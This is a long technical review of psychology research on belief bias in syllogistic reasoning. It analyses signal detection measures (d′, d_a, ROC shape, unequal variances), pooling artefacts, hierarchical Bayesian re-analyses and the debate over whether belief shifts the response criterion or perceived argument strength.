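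Singmann and Kellen (2014), in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, objected to this use of ROC shape. They pointed out that the raw acceptance rates already show above-chance performance for affirmation and below-chance performance for denial, so an ROC is not needed to see that the two should not be combined. The usual criticism of raw rates concerns comparisons between believable and unbelievable conclusions, so it does not apply here.

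They also objected to judging the shape by eye or by regression. Each ROC had only five points once the researchers combined believable and unbelievable statements, and a curve with three coefficients will come close to almost any five points that rise smoothly. More importantly, a regression does not test whether signal detection theory fits, because the theory predicts a particular family of curves and an ROC can be visibly curved without belonging to it.

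When Singmann and Kellen fitted the theory directly to the data, it matched the straight ROCs better than the curved ones. They measured misfit with G², which is larger when a model fits worse. For the combined inferences, G² was 7.95 for believable statements (p = .05) and 10.63 for unbelievable ones (p = .01). When they analysed affirmation and denial separately, the smallest G² was 13.51 (p < .01).

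Signal detection theory can fit a nearly straight ROC because the curves it predicts flatten when discriminability is low. Between false-alarm rates of .10 and .90, an ROC with a d′ of 1 rises up to 16 percentage points above a straight line joining its points at those two rates, while an ROC with a d′ of .3 rises less than 7 points above its own line. People in the conditional experiment did poorly overall because their errors on denial offset their success on affirmation, so the theory predicted an almost straight combined ROC.

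## Averaging over people and problems, and whether d′ from yes/no answers is enough

In the experiment on causal conditionals, Trippas and colleagues found that averaging over two kinds of inference turned two curved ROCs into a straight line. Most experiments on belief bias recorded only yes/no answers, and averaging also affects whether researchers can trust d′ calculated from them. They can trust it only if valid and invalid arguments vary equally in strength.

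### The case for confidence ratings

Heit and Rotello (2014), in *Traditional difference-score analyses of reasoning are flawed*, concluded that d′ is not good enough. Across two experiments, 177 people each judged 32 syllogisms, eight of each of four kinds, and rated their confidence on a six-point scale. One group in each experiment got standard instructions. The other got expanded instructions in Experiment 1 and conservative instructions in Experiment 2.

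In Heit and Rotello's simulations, described earlier, d′ gave misleading results almost as often as the interaction index, and the two scores were strongly correlated. Heit and Rotello therefore advised researchers to collect confidence ratings whenever possible.

Unequal spreads distort d′ in a predictable way. If invalid arguments have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, then z(H) = (μV − τ)/σV and z(F) = −τ, so:

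d′ = μV/σV + τ(1 − 1/σV)

When σV is 1, the last term disappears and the criterion τ has no effect on d′. When σV is greater than 1, d′ rises as the criterion gets stricter. People usually have a lower criterion for believable conclusions, so d′ will be lower for those conclusions even if people reason about them as well as they do about unbelievable ones.

Suppose μV is 1 and σV is 1.5, and people use a criterion of .75 for unbelievable conclusions and −.25 for believable ones. Their ROC points are (.23, .57) and (.60, .80). d_a is .78 in both conditions, but d′ is .92 for unbelievable conclusions and .58 for believable ones, and the interaction index is −.14. Researchers using d′ or the interaction index could therefore wrongly conclude that people reason worse about believable conclusions. If σV were 1.06, the difference in d′ would be only .06, so d′ is less reliable the more unequal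 the spreads are.

Dube and colleagues found that a model with equal spreads systematically failed to fit their rating ROCs. If that result holds for reasoning in general, researchers would have to repeat, using confidence ratings, most of the last 30 years of experiments on belief bias. Trippas and colleagues asked whether the unequal spreads were real or came from pooling different people's answers to different problems.

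### Mixing easy and hard problems

In their first example, one person judges easy valid syllogisms with a mean strength of 3, hard valid ones with a mean of 1, and invalid ones with a mean of 0. Every distribution has a spread of 1, so signal detection theory with equal spreads is exactly right for the easy and the hard syllogisms taken separately. A researcher who does not know which syllogisms are easy has to treat all the valid ones as one group.

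| Criterion | F | H, easy | H, hard | H, pooled | d′ from the pooled rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | .05 | .913 | .261 | .587 | 1.86 |
| .82 | .21 | .985 | .571 | .778 | 1.59 |
| 0 | .50 | .999 | .841 | .920 | 1.41 |
| −.82 | .79 | 1.000 | .966 | .983 | 1.29 |
| −1.64 | .95 | 1.000 | .996 | .998 | 1.23 |

The average of the two means is 2, but the pooled d′ is below 2 at every criterion and falls as the criterion gets more lenient. Trippas and colleagues fitted the unequal-spread model to the five pooled points and got a mean of 1.88 and a spread of 1.32. A researcher who saw only these numbers would conclude that valid arguments vary more in strength than invalid ones, and that d′ is unsafe.

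Each sort of valid argument has a variance of 1, and the two sorts' means lie 1 above and 1 below their average, which adds another 1. The pooled distribution therefore has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The fitted spread is slightly smaller because a mixture of two normal distributions is not normal. Collecting more answers would not remove the error, because the estimate would converge on 1.32.

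The same numbers apply when a researcher pools the answers of two people, one with a d′ of 3 and the other with a d′ of 1.

Pooling does not always have this effect. In the example, all the invalid arguments have the same mean. If their means varied as much as those of the valid arguments, pooling would widen both distributions, and the ratio of the spreads would stay close to 1. Pratte, Rouder and Morey earlier used the same example for recognition memory in *Separating Mnemonic Process From Participant and Item Effects*, with slightly different criteria and an apparent spread of 1.39. They then tested whether pooling explained the unequal spreads that memory researchers usually find.

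Averaging over people and words did not cause the unequal spreads in one memory experiment, which tested 97 students on 480 words, half of which they had studied. A model that allowed for differences among people and words put the spread for studied words at 1.36 times the spread for new words. Pooling the data over both people and words gave a ratio of 1.26. People and words varied about as much for new words as for studied ones, so pooling widened both distributions and brought the ratio closer to 1. The unequal spreads are therefore real for memory, but only data from reasoning experiments can show whether they are real for reasoning.

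Pooling also made the results look more certain than they were. The 95% interval for d′ was .28 wide in the full model and .05 wide after full pooling.

### Mixing strict and lenient people

Pooling can also make people seem to reason worse than they do. In another example from Trippas and colleagues, two people both have a d′ of 1. One has a strict criterion of 1.5 and the other a lenient criterion of 0, so their ROC points are (.07, .31) and (.50, .84). The average of these points is (.28, .57), which gives a d′ of only .76.

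This happens because the ROC is curved. Both people are on the same curve, but the point halfway between them is below it. The pooled d′ is therefore too low whenever people have the same skill but different criteria.

This can produce a false effect of belief. Suppose two people each have a d′ of 1. Both use a criterion of .75 for unbelievable conclusions, but for believable ones, one uses 1.5 and the other uses 0. The pooled d′ would be 1 for unbelievable conclusions and .76 for believable ones, although belief did not affect either person's discriminability. Differences in criteria could also hide a real effect.

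Analysing each person separately avoids these errors, but in most of these experiments a person judges only 8 or 16 arguments of each kind, so the estimates are very noisy and a researcher can easily miss a real difference.

### A model with separate people, problems and studies

Trippas and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which is a compromise between pooling everyone and analysing each person alone. The model gives each person her own parameters, treats them as draws from a distribution across people, and estimates the parameters and the distribution together. If someone has given only a few answers, her estimates move towards the group average, which is known as partial pooling.

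They treated syllogism forms and studies in the same way. A form is the logical skeleton of a syllogism, such as "No A are B; some C are B; so some C are not A". For valid and invalid arguments separately, the model has:

mean strength = overall mean + study's deviation + person's deviation + form's deviation

The spreads have the same structure, but on a logarithmic scale to keep them above zero. Each person also has their own criteria for the six ratings.

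The method is Bayesian. The researchers start with a prior distribution, which gives how plausible each value of a parameter is before they see the data, and then use the data to update it to a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with probability .95, if the model and the prior are right.

The data came from 22 studies, four of them unpublished, with 993 people who gave about 53,000 ratings in all. The researchers had each person's individual answers. They counted some conditions of the same experiment as separate studies. The data included experiments by Dube and colleagues and by Heit and Rotello, and the font study by Trippas and colleagues.

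The table shows the main estimates, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. The spread ratio is σV/σI.

| Analysis | Conclusion | Spread ratio | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Believable | 1.06 [.95, 1.17] | .62 [.46, .78] |
| | Unbelievable | 1.09 [.96, 1.23] | .67 [.52, .83] |
| Ignoring differences among forms | Believable | 1.05 [.97, 1.12] | .60 [.47, .74] |
| | Unbelievable | 1.05 [.98, 1.13] | .64 [.50, .78] |
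| Ignoring differences among forms and people | Believable | 1.03 [.99, 1.08] | .46 [.35, .58] |
| | Unbelievable | 1.21 [1.14, 1.28] | .47 [.35, .59] |

In the full model, both spread ratios are close to 1, and their intervals include 1. Trippas and colleagues concluded that the simpler model with equal spreads is adequate, so researchers can use d′ without collecting confidence ratings. The two values of d_a are close to each other, equivalent to about 67% and 68% correct in a forced-choice task. Trippas and colleagues concluded that believability does not affect discriminability on average, as Dube and colleagues had argued.

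When they pooled people within each study, as most earlier researchers had done, the spread ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21 and its interval no longer included 1. They think pooling explains why earlier studies rejected equal spreads, but this is only a partial explanation, because the ratio for believable conclusions was still 1.03 after pooling. Pooling also lowered d_a by about a quarter for both kinds of conclusion, as expected from the example of the strict and lenient people.

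The exception was a study in which 47 participants judged simple syllogisms and got nearly all of them right. Its spread ratio was clearly above 1. Trippas and colleagues infer that the assumption of equal spreads fails when performance is close to perfect, which is rare in research on syllogisms.

### How much the estimates leave open

The spreads may not be exactly equal. For unbelievable conclusions, the interval extends to 1.23, so it includes the 1.21 from pooling. The researchers tested their method on a simulated data set of the same size with a true ratio of 1.5, and recovered 1.48 and 1.45. The data could therefore have revealed an inequality as large as those in memory research, but this test gives little evidence that they could have revealed a ratio of 1.1 or 1.2.

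In the combined 1983 data, d′ was .76 higher for unbelievable conclusions, and the two criteria were about 1.8 apart. By the formula above, a spread ratio of 1.09 would produce a false difference in d′ of about .15, and a ratio of 1.23 would produce about .34, both less than half of the .76. A single ROC through both 1983 points needs a ratio of about 1.7, which is well outside the intervals. Unequal spreads are therefore unlikely to explain the whole 1983 interaction, though the pooled answers may also hide differences in people's criteria.

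The estimates are also consistent with a modest effect of belief on discriminability. The researchers fitted the model separately to believable and unbelievable conclusions, and d_a was .05 higher for the unbelievable ones. If the two values are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −.17 to .27. The upper end is equivalent to about 64% correct for believable conclusions and 71% for unbelievable ones. So the data are evidence against an average difference as large as the one in 1983, but not against a difference like the .19 in the font study. A joint model of both kinds of conclusion might give a narrower interval, since the same people judged both.

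### Bayes factors and the priors behind them

Trippas and colleagues reported stronger support for equality using Bayes factors. They calculated the posterior probability that the spread ratio was between .99 and 1.01, and divided it by the prior probability of the same range. The result was 17.28 for believable conclusions and 11.84 for unbelievable ones. They used the same method to test whether the two values of d_a differed by less than .01, and got 7.34.

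These numbers depend heavily on the prior. A prior spread over a huge range of ratios gives very little probability to the narrow range around 1, and dividing by that small probability produces a large Bayes factor. The published intervals and Bayes factors imply that the prior probability of a ratio between .99 and 1.01 was only about half a percent.

A researcher might reasonably expect the ratio to be between about .6 and 1.4, which corresponds to a normal prior centred on 1 with a standard deviation of .2. If the published intervals are treated as normal curves, this prior would give Bayes factors of about 2 and 1.4. For the difference in d_a, a normal prior with a standard deviation of .3 would reduce the Bayes factor from 7.34 to about 2.6. These figures are rough, but with these priors the evidence for equality would be weak rather than strong.

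The researchers repeated the analysis with different priors and got almost the same estimates and Bayes factors. But the new priors were wider than the originals, and narrower priors would weaken the case. The estimates are much less sensitive to the prior than the Bayes factors are, because 53,000 ratings outweigh any reasonable prior, so the estimates are a better guide to what the data show.

### A test without confidence ratings

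All of these estimates came from confidence ratings, and asking for ratings may change how people decide. Trippas and colleagues therefore tested the equal-spread model with a forced-choice experiment. Equal spreads produce an ROC curve that is symmetric about the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

The test relies on a theorem by Iverson and Bamber about two tasks. In the first, a person has to pick out the one valid argument among several invalid ones, and in the second, the one invalid argument among several valid ones. The ROC is symmetric if and only if she is equally accurate in both tasks for every number of arguments. With equal spreads, the distributions of valid and invalid arguments are mirror images, so reversing the strength scale turns one task into the other. The theorem does not require normal distributions.

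The researchers recruited 125 people online and gave each of them 24 trials with two, three or four abstract syllogisms side by side. People picked the valid argument in one half of the experiment and the invalid one in the other. The table shows the researchers' estimates of the proportion correct. The last three columns show what signal detection theory predicts for different spread ratios, with d_a set at .43 to match the average result for two arguments. Each cell gives accuracy for picking the valid argument and then for picking the invalid one.

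| Arguments shown | Observed | Equal spreads | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .64, .60 | .62, .62 | .62, .62 | .62, .62 |
| 3 | .43, .43 | .46, .46 | .48, .45 | .50, .43 |
| 4 | .38, .34 | .37, .37 | .40, .35 | .43, .32 |

People were about equally accurate in both tasks. In a probit regression, the effect of which argument they had to pick was −.03 (interval −.08 to .02), and the Bayes factor for no effect was 69.72.

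The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from that number. The trials with two arguments cannot test symmetry, because picking the valid argument from a pair is the same as rejecting the invalid one, so accuracy should in theory be equal whatever the spreads. The observed gap of .04 in those trials must come from chance or from the wording of the task. With three or four arguments, the results count against a ratio of 1.5, but they fit a ratio of 1.2 about as well as they fit equal spreads. The interval around each observed proportion extends about .05 on either side, which is as large as the gap that a ratio of 1.2 would produce.

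The prior is again very wide, with a reported standard deviation of 16 for effects on the probit scale, where one unit is the difference between 50% and 84% correct. With a standard deviation of .2, the Bayes factor would be about 4.

### Sixteen forms

A syllogism can take 512 different forms, of which 27 are valid. In 21 of the 22 studies, all the syllogisms came from the same 16 forms. The remaining study, of simple syllogisms, used other forms and was the only one with clearly unequal spreads. Its participants scored nearly full marks, so ceiling performance is a plausible explanation, but the data are not enough to separate the effect of high scores from that of the different forms.

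Most differences among the 16 forms were small, but people found two valid forms especially hard to recognise. One was "No B are A; some B are C; so some C are not A", and the other was the same except that its first premise was "No A are B". These forms are also among the hardest when people see only the premises and have to produce their own conclusion. An earlier meta-analysis by Khemlani and Johnson-Laird ranked the two premise pairs 55th and 61st in difficulty out of 64.

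The order of difficulty for invalid forms differed between the two tasks. The two invalid forms that people found hardest to reject were relatively easy in the production task, ranking 22nd and 15th. Results from experiments in which people judge a given conclusion may therefore not apply when people have to find the conclusion themselves.

The number of problems may matter too. Klauer and colleagues, who found that belief affected detection, gave each person at most 12 syllogisms, while people in the 22 studies judged 32 or 64. Someone who expects a long session may put less effort into each problem, and Trippas and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why the two sets of studies had different results.

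### Hierarchical probit regression step by step

Trippas and colleagues recommend that researchers analyse yes/no answers with a hierarchical version of the probit regression described earlier. The formula stays the same, but its coefficients for overall willingness to accept (m), validity (a), believability (b) and their interaction (k) now differ from person to person, and m and b also include an adjustment for the form. The procedure is as follows:

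1. Put every answer on its own row, with the person, the syllogism form, the validity and believability (coded as before) and the response (1 for "valid", 0 for "invalid"). Do not average the answers first.
2. Let all four coefficients vary across people. Let m and b vary across forms. The validity coefficient cannot vary within a form, because each form is either always valid or always invalid.
3. Choose priors and fit the model. Trippas and colleagues used rstanarm, a package for the statistics program R, which needs only a few lines of code.
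4. Convert the average coefficients to signal detection measures, as in an ordinary probit regression (2a for the average d′, 2b for the difference in c and 4k for the difference in d′).
5. Use the fitted model to simulate new answers, and compare them with the real ones. If people got nearly everything right, do not assume equal spreads.

Rates of 0 or 1 need no correction, because the model never calculates d′ from one person's raw rates. If a person accepts every believable conclusion, their estimate is pulled toward the group's.

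Trippas and colleagues applied the method to the yes/no answers of 182 people in the largest of the 22 studies. Their regression also included a score on a test of reflective thinking. The estimates were .42 for both a and b, and −.05 for k (interval −.09 to −.01). These give an average d′ of .84, a difference of .84 in c, and a d′ that is .20 lower for believable conclusions (interval .04 to .36).

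In this study the recommended method found a small effect of belief on discriminability, about the size of the effect in the font study. Unequal spreads matter for an effect this small. With criteria this far apart, a spread ratio of 1.09 would produce a false difference of about .07 in d′, and a ratio of 1.23 about .17. If the true ratio is at the upper end of the interval, most of the .20 could be an artefact. For an effect of this size, d_a from confidence ratings is the safer measure.

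For larger effects, researchers can re-analyse old experiments if they have the individual answers. Published tables usually give only group averages, and fitting a probit regression to those reintroduces the errors of pooling. The method also doesn't settle whether signal detection theory is the right model. Trippas and colleagues compared two versions of the theory, and a supporter of the threshold model could fit a hierarchical version of that model to the same answers, as Winiger and colleagues did with their own data.

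The advice also does not carry over to memory research. Levi and colleagues, who mostly had memory tests in mind, tell researchers to replace d′ with d_a. Their advice is sound for memory, given that Pratte and colleagues found a ratio of 1.36 after allowing for differences among people and words. With that ratio and criteria .84 apart, d′ would differ by about .22 between two conditions in which people remembered equally well.

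## Whether belief moves the criterion or the perceived strength of arguments

On average, the 22 studies that Trippas and colleagues re-analysed fit the view of Dube and colleagues that a believable conclusion lowers the criterion and leaves discriminability about the same. In signal detection theory, the same result could also arise if the criterion stayed where it was and a believable conclusion made valid and invalid arguments seem stronger by the same amount.

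### Two explanations for the same answers

Suppose a person perceives invalid arguments as having a mean strength of 0 and valid ones a mean strength of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Her criterion for accepting arguments with unbelievable conclusions is .75. The table shows two ways belief could make her accept more arguments.

| | Invalid mean | Valid mean | Criterion | F | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
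| Unbelievable conclusion | 0 | 1 | .75 | .23 | .60 |
| Believable, if the criterion moves | 0 | 1 | .25 | .40 | .77 |
| Believable, if strength rises | .5 | 1.5 | .75 | .40 | .77 |

The last two rows have the same rates because her answer depends only on the distance between an argument's strength and the criterion, and both changes shift that distance by .5 for every argument. Similarly, an exam's pass rate could rise because the examiners lowered the pass mark by five points or because every candidate scored five points more.

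Confidence ratings do not help distinguish a shift in the criterion from a shift in perceived strength. Suppose that when conclusions are unbelievable, the perceived strength of arguments is normally distributed with a mean of 0 for invalid arguments and 1 for valid ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A reasoner gives her top confidence rating to arguments stronger than 1.5. For believable conclusions, she could lower that criterion to 1, or both means could rise by .5. Either way, she gives the top rating to 16% of invalid arguments and 50% of valid ones. Lowering her other criteria by .5 also has the same effect as raising both means by .5, so the two explanations predict the same points on the ROC.

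If belief adds strength and the criteria stay fixed, all five criteria on a six-point rating scale must appear to move by the same distance, so unequal shifts would be evidence against the strength explanation. Equal shifts would not be evidence against the criterion explanation, because a model in which each criterion moves freely can also move them all by the same distance.

Perception researchers have the same problem when they ask why people judge an image differently after looking at others. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* explains that signal detection theory gives the position of the criterion relative to a person's internal responses, but not the absolute position of either. Recordings from neurons can sometimes settle the question for perception, but psychologists have no such recording of how strong an argument seems.

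Winiger and colleagues point out that the threshold model does not have this ambiguity, because changes in guessing and changes in detection affect the answers differently. But it avoids the ambiguity only by counting mistakes in reasoning as guesses.

### How the choice of zero decides the answer

Singmann and Kellen, in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, argued that researchers had built the criterion explanation into their models. They started from the mean strengths of the four kinds of argument, which are valid or invalid and have believable or unbelievable conclusions. If the mean for invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions is set to zero, validity adds v, a believable conclusion adds b, and the two together add a further k.

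| | Unbelievable conclusion | Believable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 0 | b |
| Valid | v | v + b + k |

If the spreads are all 1, d′ is v for unbelievable conclusions and v + k for believable ones, because b cancels out. Researchers usually set the mean for invalid arguments to 0 for both kinds of conclusion, which assumes that b is 0. If b is positive, the model can only represent the added strength as a lower criterion for believable conclusions. The analysis can therefore detect an effect of belief on strength only when k is not 0, meaning that belief changes discriminability.

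A different choice of zero makes the same belief bias look like an effect on strength. In their 2018 re-analysis, Trippas and colleagues fixed each person's lowest and highest criteria at 0 and 1, a scale they chose for convenience, and estimated all the means. The mean for invalid arguments was .62 when the conclusion was believable and .32 when it was not. For valid arguments, the means were 1.05 and .79. On this scale, believable conclusions raise the mean strength of invalid arguments by .30 and that of valid ones by .26. The choice of scale does not affect the model's fit or its estimates of discriminability.

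When belief also changes discriminability, the size of the apparent response bias depends on where we measure the criterion from. In the combined 1983 data, assuming equal spreads, the criterion for believable conclusions is 1.83 lower if we measure it from the mean of the invalid arguments, 1.46 lower from the midpoint between the two means, as c does, and 1.08 lower from the mean of the valid arguments. If the criterion did not move, belief instead added 1.83 to the strength of invalid arguments and 1.08 to the strength of valid ones. This roughly matches the prediction of misinterpreted necessity that belief mainly affects invalid arguments.

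In their reply, *Alleviating the concerns with the SDT approach to reasoning*, Trippas, Verde and Handley (2015) accepted that both explanations fit the data, but not that this makes signal detection theory uninformative. They argued that the ambiguity arises only if belief strengthens valid and invalid arguments by exactly the same amount, and that the model can still distinguish a change in discriminability from anything that might be a response bias. They added that memory researchers face the same ambiguity and reduce it by using manipulations that plausibly affect only response bias.

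They are right about discriminability. But the 22 studies found average increases of .30 and .26, which is close to the special case in which the model cannot distinguish a shift in the criterion from a change in the perceived strength of arguments. The claim that belief bias is only a response bias concerns this case, so the ROCs alone cannot support it.

### Moving the criterion from one argument to the next

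Singmann and Kellen also thought the criterion explanation implausible. Most belief bias experiments mix believable and unbelievable conclusions at random, so a person with two criteria would have to switch between them from one argument to the next. Memory research suggested that people seldom do this. *Strength-based criterion shifts in recognition memory* (Singer, 2009) describes how people who learn one list of words well and another poorly tend to use a more lenient criterion for the poorly learned list. When a test mixes well-learned and poorly learned words, they often use one criterion for both.

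Trippas, Verde and Handley replied that the words in such tests differ only in how familiar they feel, so people have no outward sign of when to switch criteria, whereas they can see at once whether a conclusion is believable. They cited memory studies in which people did switch when the items visibly differed, but called it an open question whether people do so when judging arguments.

Other memory experiments also suggest that people can switch:

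- Hicks and Starns, in *Strength cues and blocking at test promote reliable within-list criterion shifts*, had people study some words once and others four times. The criterion shifted reliably when the test came in blocks of weak or strong words and the colour of the print showed which kind was being tested.
- In *Cue quality and criterion setting in recognition memory* (2018), people judged whether they had seen a scene before. They were more willing to say "yes" when the test picture was blurred, even though blurred and clear pictures came in the same test.
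- In *Examining Event-Related Potential (ERP) Correlates of Decision Bias in Recognition Memory Judgments*, a cue before each test item told people whether to be lenient or strict. Other parts of the test kept the same instruction for 160 items. Of 32 people, 8 failed to follow the instructions in at least one of these two conditions.

These results weaken the claim that switching criteria is implausible, but experimenters do not tell participants in belief bias studies to be lenient about believable conclusions. The experiments behind these results also infer the criterion from how often people say "yes", so they partly share the ambiguity between a change in criterion and a change in perceived strength. For instance, blurring could make every picture seem a little more familiar.

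### A model with two steps

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, gave believable and unbelievable conclusions to different people. This avoided the question of whether one person switches criteria between the two kinds of conclusion, because nobody disputes that two groups can have different criteria.

They also changed the model. The usual analysis merges each answer and its confidence rating into one scale, as if people had made a single judgement. The resulting ROCs often have a slight elbow where the "valid" and "invalid" answers meet, which the usual smooth curve does not match. Stephens and colleagues therefore modelled the two steps separately:

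1. An argument has strength x, and the person answers "valid" if x is above her criterion c.
2. She rates her confidence using x*, a noisy memory of x. This may also include evidence that she gathered after answering. One set of thresholds turns x* into a rating after a "valid" answer, and another set does so after an "invalid" answer.

For example, suppose the criterion c is 1 and a participant perceives an argument's strength as 1.1. She answers "valid", but by the time she rates her confidence, the perceived strength x* has fallen to .8. Because she has already answered, she reports low confidence in "valid". In the one-step model, a strength of .8 would have made her answer "invalid".

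### Believability within and between groups

In Experiment 1, 38 students each judged 64 syllogisms, half with believable conclusions and half with unbelievable ones. In Experiment 2, 40 students judged 32 syllogisms with believable conclusions, and 39 others judged 32 with unbelievable ones. Half the syllogisms of each kind were valid.

The 16 forms came from the belief bias experiment by Dube and colleagues. Reversing two words changed whether a conclusion was believable, as in "some drinks are not beers" and "some beers are not drinks". The premises linked the two words through a nonsense word ("no beers are krabbers"), so that they would be neither believable nor unbelievable. After each answer, students rated their confidence from 50 (guessing) to 100 (certain) in steps of ten.

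The table gives the endorsement rates and the d′ and c that follow from them.

| | Conclusion | F | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (same people) | Believable | .56 | .83 | .80 | −.55 |
| | Unbelievable | .37 | .71 | .89 | −.11 |
| Experiment 2 (different people) | Believable | .58 | .82 | .71 | −.56 |
| | Unbelievable | .34 | .75 | 1.09 | −.13 |

An analysis of variance found the usual interaction in both experiments (p = .02 and p = .002). In the two-step model, however, forcing discriminability to be the same for both kinds of conclusion did not significantly worsen the fit (p = .63 and p = .97), whereas forcing the criterion to be the same made it much worse (p < .001 in both). Stephens, Dunn and Hayes reached the same conclusion from experiments with these two designs in a later journal article, *Belief bias is response bias* (2019).

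The model did not fit Experiment 1 perfectly (p = .03), but this is weak evidence against it because the researchers pooled everyone's answers, which can mislead. Trippas, Verde and Handley fitted the ordinary signal detection model to ratings of unbelievable syllogisms from 131 people. It failed badly on the pooled ratings (p < .001) but failed for only 4 people when fitted to each person separately, though a test on one person's few ratings would detect only large misfits.

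The finding of equal discriminability in Experiment 2 is less secure than p = .97 suggests. The yes/no answers give a d′ of 1.09 for unbelievable conclusions and .71 for believable ones. Both points could lie on one ROC only if the standard deviation for valid arguments were about 2.5 times that for invalid ones, which would be extreme. The test had one degree of freedom, so it probably forced only the distance between the means to be equal and let the standard deviations differ between believable and unbelievable conclusions. Such a test could miss a real difference in discriminability. For example, suppose the means are 1 apart for both kinds of conclusion and the invalid standard deviation is 1, but the valid standard deviation is 1.31 for believable conclusions and .87 for unbelievable ones. These values reproduce all four rates in Experiment 2 exactly, yet d_a is .86 for believable conclusions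 and 1.07 for unbelievable ones.

### Does the effect between groups rule out argument strength?

Stephens and colleagues also fitted the Experiment 1 data with a version of their model in which belief raised the strength of arguments and the criteria stayed fixed. This version fitted adequately (p = .07) with eight fewer parameters than the unrestricted model, so they relied on Experiment 2 to choose between the explanations.

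They reasoned that each group, seeing only one kind of conclusion, would set its criterion to suit those arguments. If believable conclusions make all arguments seem stronger, the group that sees them should set a correspondingly higher criterion, and both groups should accept equally many arguments. If belief changes the criterion instead, the group that sees believable conclusions should still accept more arguments, as it did.

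The table shows what each explanation predicts, using the numbers from the first example.

| Explanation | Believable group (F, H) | Unbelievable group (F, H) |
|---|---|---|
| Same strengths, criteria of .25 and .75 | (.40, .77) | (.23, .60) |
| Belief adds .5 to strength, and each group puts its criterion midway between its own two means | (.31, .69) | (.31, .69) |
| Belief adds .5 to strength, and both groups use a criterion of .75 | (.40, .77) | (.23, .60) |

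The results rule out the account in the second row, but the account in the third row predicts the same results as the one in the first. The inference therefore depends on whether people adjust their criterion to the arguments they see.

There are reasons to doubt that students adjust their criterion when most arguments seem convincing. Stephens and colleagues mention no feedback, so a student who found most arguments convincing could not easily tell that only half were valid. All the students also began with the same four practice problems, two valid and two invalid, with abstract content such as "All M are P". If they settled on a criterion then, both groups would have started with the same one. The believable group went on to accept 70% of its arguments, although half were invalid, so these students did not correct for accepting too many, whether belief moved their criterion or the perceived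 strength of the arguments.

Memory research gives the argument some support, since people tend to use different criteria for well-learned and poorly learned lists. But researchers disagree about how people set these criteria. In some theories, people base the criterion on the list they study, and in others, on the list on which they are tested (Koop, Criss and Pardini, 2019). Reasoning experiments have no study list, so people would adjust as the argument requires only if they set the criterion from the test items.

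Memory researchers have a dispute like the one about belief bias, over whether the criterion moves or the familiarity of the words changes, with familiarity in place of argument strength. People who have studied a list more thoroughly recognise more of its words and wrongly accept fewer new ones. The usual explanation is that they know they have learned the list well and so require more familiarity before saying "yes". Criss (2010) argues instead that new words seem less familiar when people compare them with well-learned ones.

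Believability changed c by .44 in Experiment 1 and by .43 in Experiment 2. If belief made arguments seem stronger and people partly adjusted their criterion, the effect should have been smaller between groups. So either belief changed the criterion, or it changed the perceived strength of arguments and people hardly adjusted their criterion. Stephens and colleagues made the second possibility less attractive, since it needs an extra assumption, but did not rule it out.

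Response times might distinguish the two explanations. In the diffusion model, a person gathers evidence over time until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. Criss treated memory strength as the rate at which evidence builds up and the criterion as the starting point between the boundaries. Starting closer to "valid" mainly affects fast answers, while stronger evidence also affects slow ones. Trippas and colleagues recommend models of this kind for syllogisms. Response times might still not settle the question, because a supporter of the criterion explanation can also argue that belief moves the point at which evidence begins to count in favour of "valid", which changes the rate for every argument by the same amount.

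### What "response bias" can mean

In these experiments, a response bias is a pattern of answers in which belief raises acceptance of valid and invalid arguments by about the same amount on the strength scale. Several mental processes could produce this pattern. A person might finish reasoning and then require less strength to accept a conclusion she believes. Or she might read the premises more charitably when she believes the conclusion, so that valid and invalid arguments both seem stronger. In the second case, belief affects her reasoning even though her discriminability is unchanged.

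*When fast logic meets slow belief* suggests that belief bias may instead come from averaging over two strategies, one that answers by validity and one that answers by belief. Suppose people answer by belief on a fifth of the problems, and on the rest accept 80% of valid arguments and 40% of invalid ones. Overall, they will accept 84% of valid and 52% of invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable, and 64% and 32% when it is unbelievable. The difference in c is .58 and the difference in d′ only .12, so a researcher would probably report a criterion shift even though no one's criterion changed. However, this simple mixture gives an interaction index of exactly 0, and the index was −.07 and −.17 in the experiments by Stephens and colleagues.

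The word "bias" can also mislead, because it suggests a departure from good reasoning. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues, in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, argue that theories that treat reasoning as probabilistic do not need the contrast between logic and belief. In everyday life it is often sensible to find an argument more convincing when its conclusion is probably true. Doing so is a mistake in these experiments because the instructions ask only whether the conclusion must follow from the premises.

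Findings about discriminability do not depend on which explanation is right, because a lower criterion and an equal rise in strength both leave the distance between the valid and invalid distributions unchanged. If people discriminate equally well whether conclusions are believable or unbelievable, that is evidence against any theory in which the average person looks harder for counterexamples to unbelievable ones. If discriminability differs, as d′ does by .76 in the combined 1983 data, and the model has the right distributions and spreads, then belief must have changed the strengths of valid and invalid arguments by different amounts.

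## Forced-choice tests and differences between reasoners

The dispute over whether belief changes the criterion or the perceived strength of arguments matters less in the forced-choice task, where a person picks the valid one of two arguments and needs no criterion. In the basic belief bias version, both arguments have the same conclusion, such as "some tools are not saws". The first argument's premises are "no saws are veemers" and "some tools are veemers" ("veemers" is a nonsense word). The second argument's premises are "no tools are veemers" and "some saws are veemers". Only the first argument is valid.

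A person who believes both conclusions equally cannot use belief to choose between the arguments. A general tendency to say "valid" does not help her either, because she must call exactly one of them valid.

### Why the choice removes response bias

In signal detection theory, a reasoner taking a forced-choice test compares the strength of the valid argument, V, with that of the invalid one, I. If a believable conclusion adds b to both, she compares V + b with I + b, and b cancels out. Her accuracy, which equals the area under her ROC, therefore depends only on discriminability.

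The threshold model leads to the same conclusion. She answers correctly if she detects that one argument is valid or that the other is invalid. If she detects neither, she guesses and is right half the time. If the two detections are independent:

proportion correct = 1 − ½(1 − Dv)(1 − Di)

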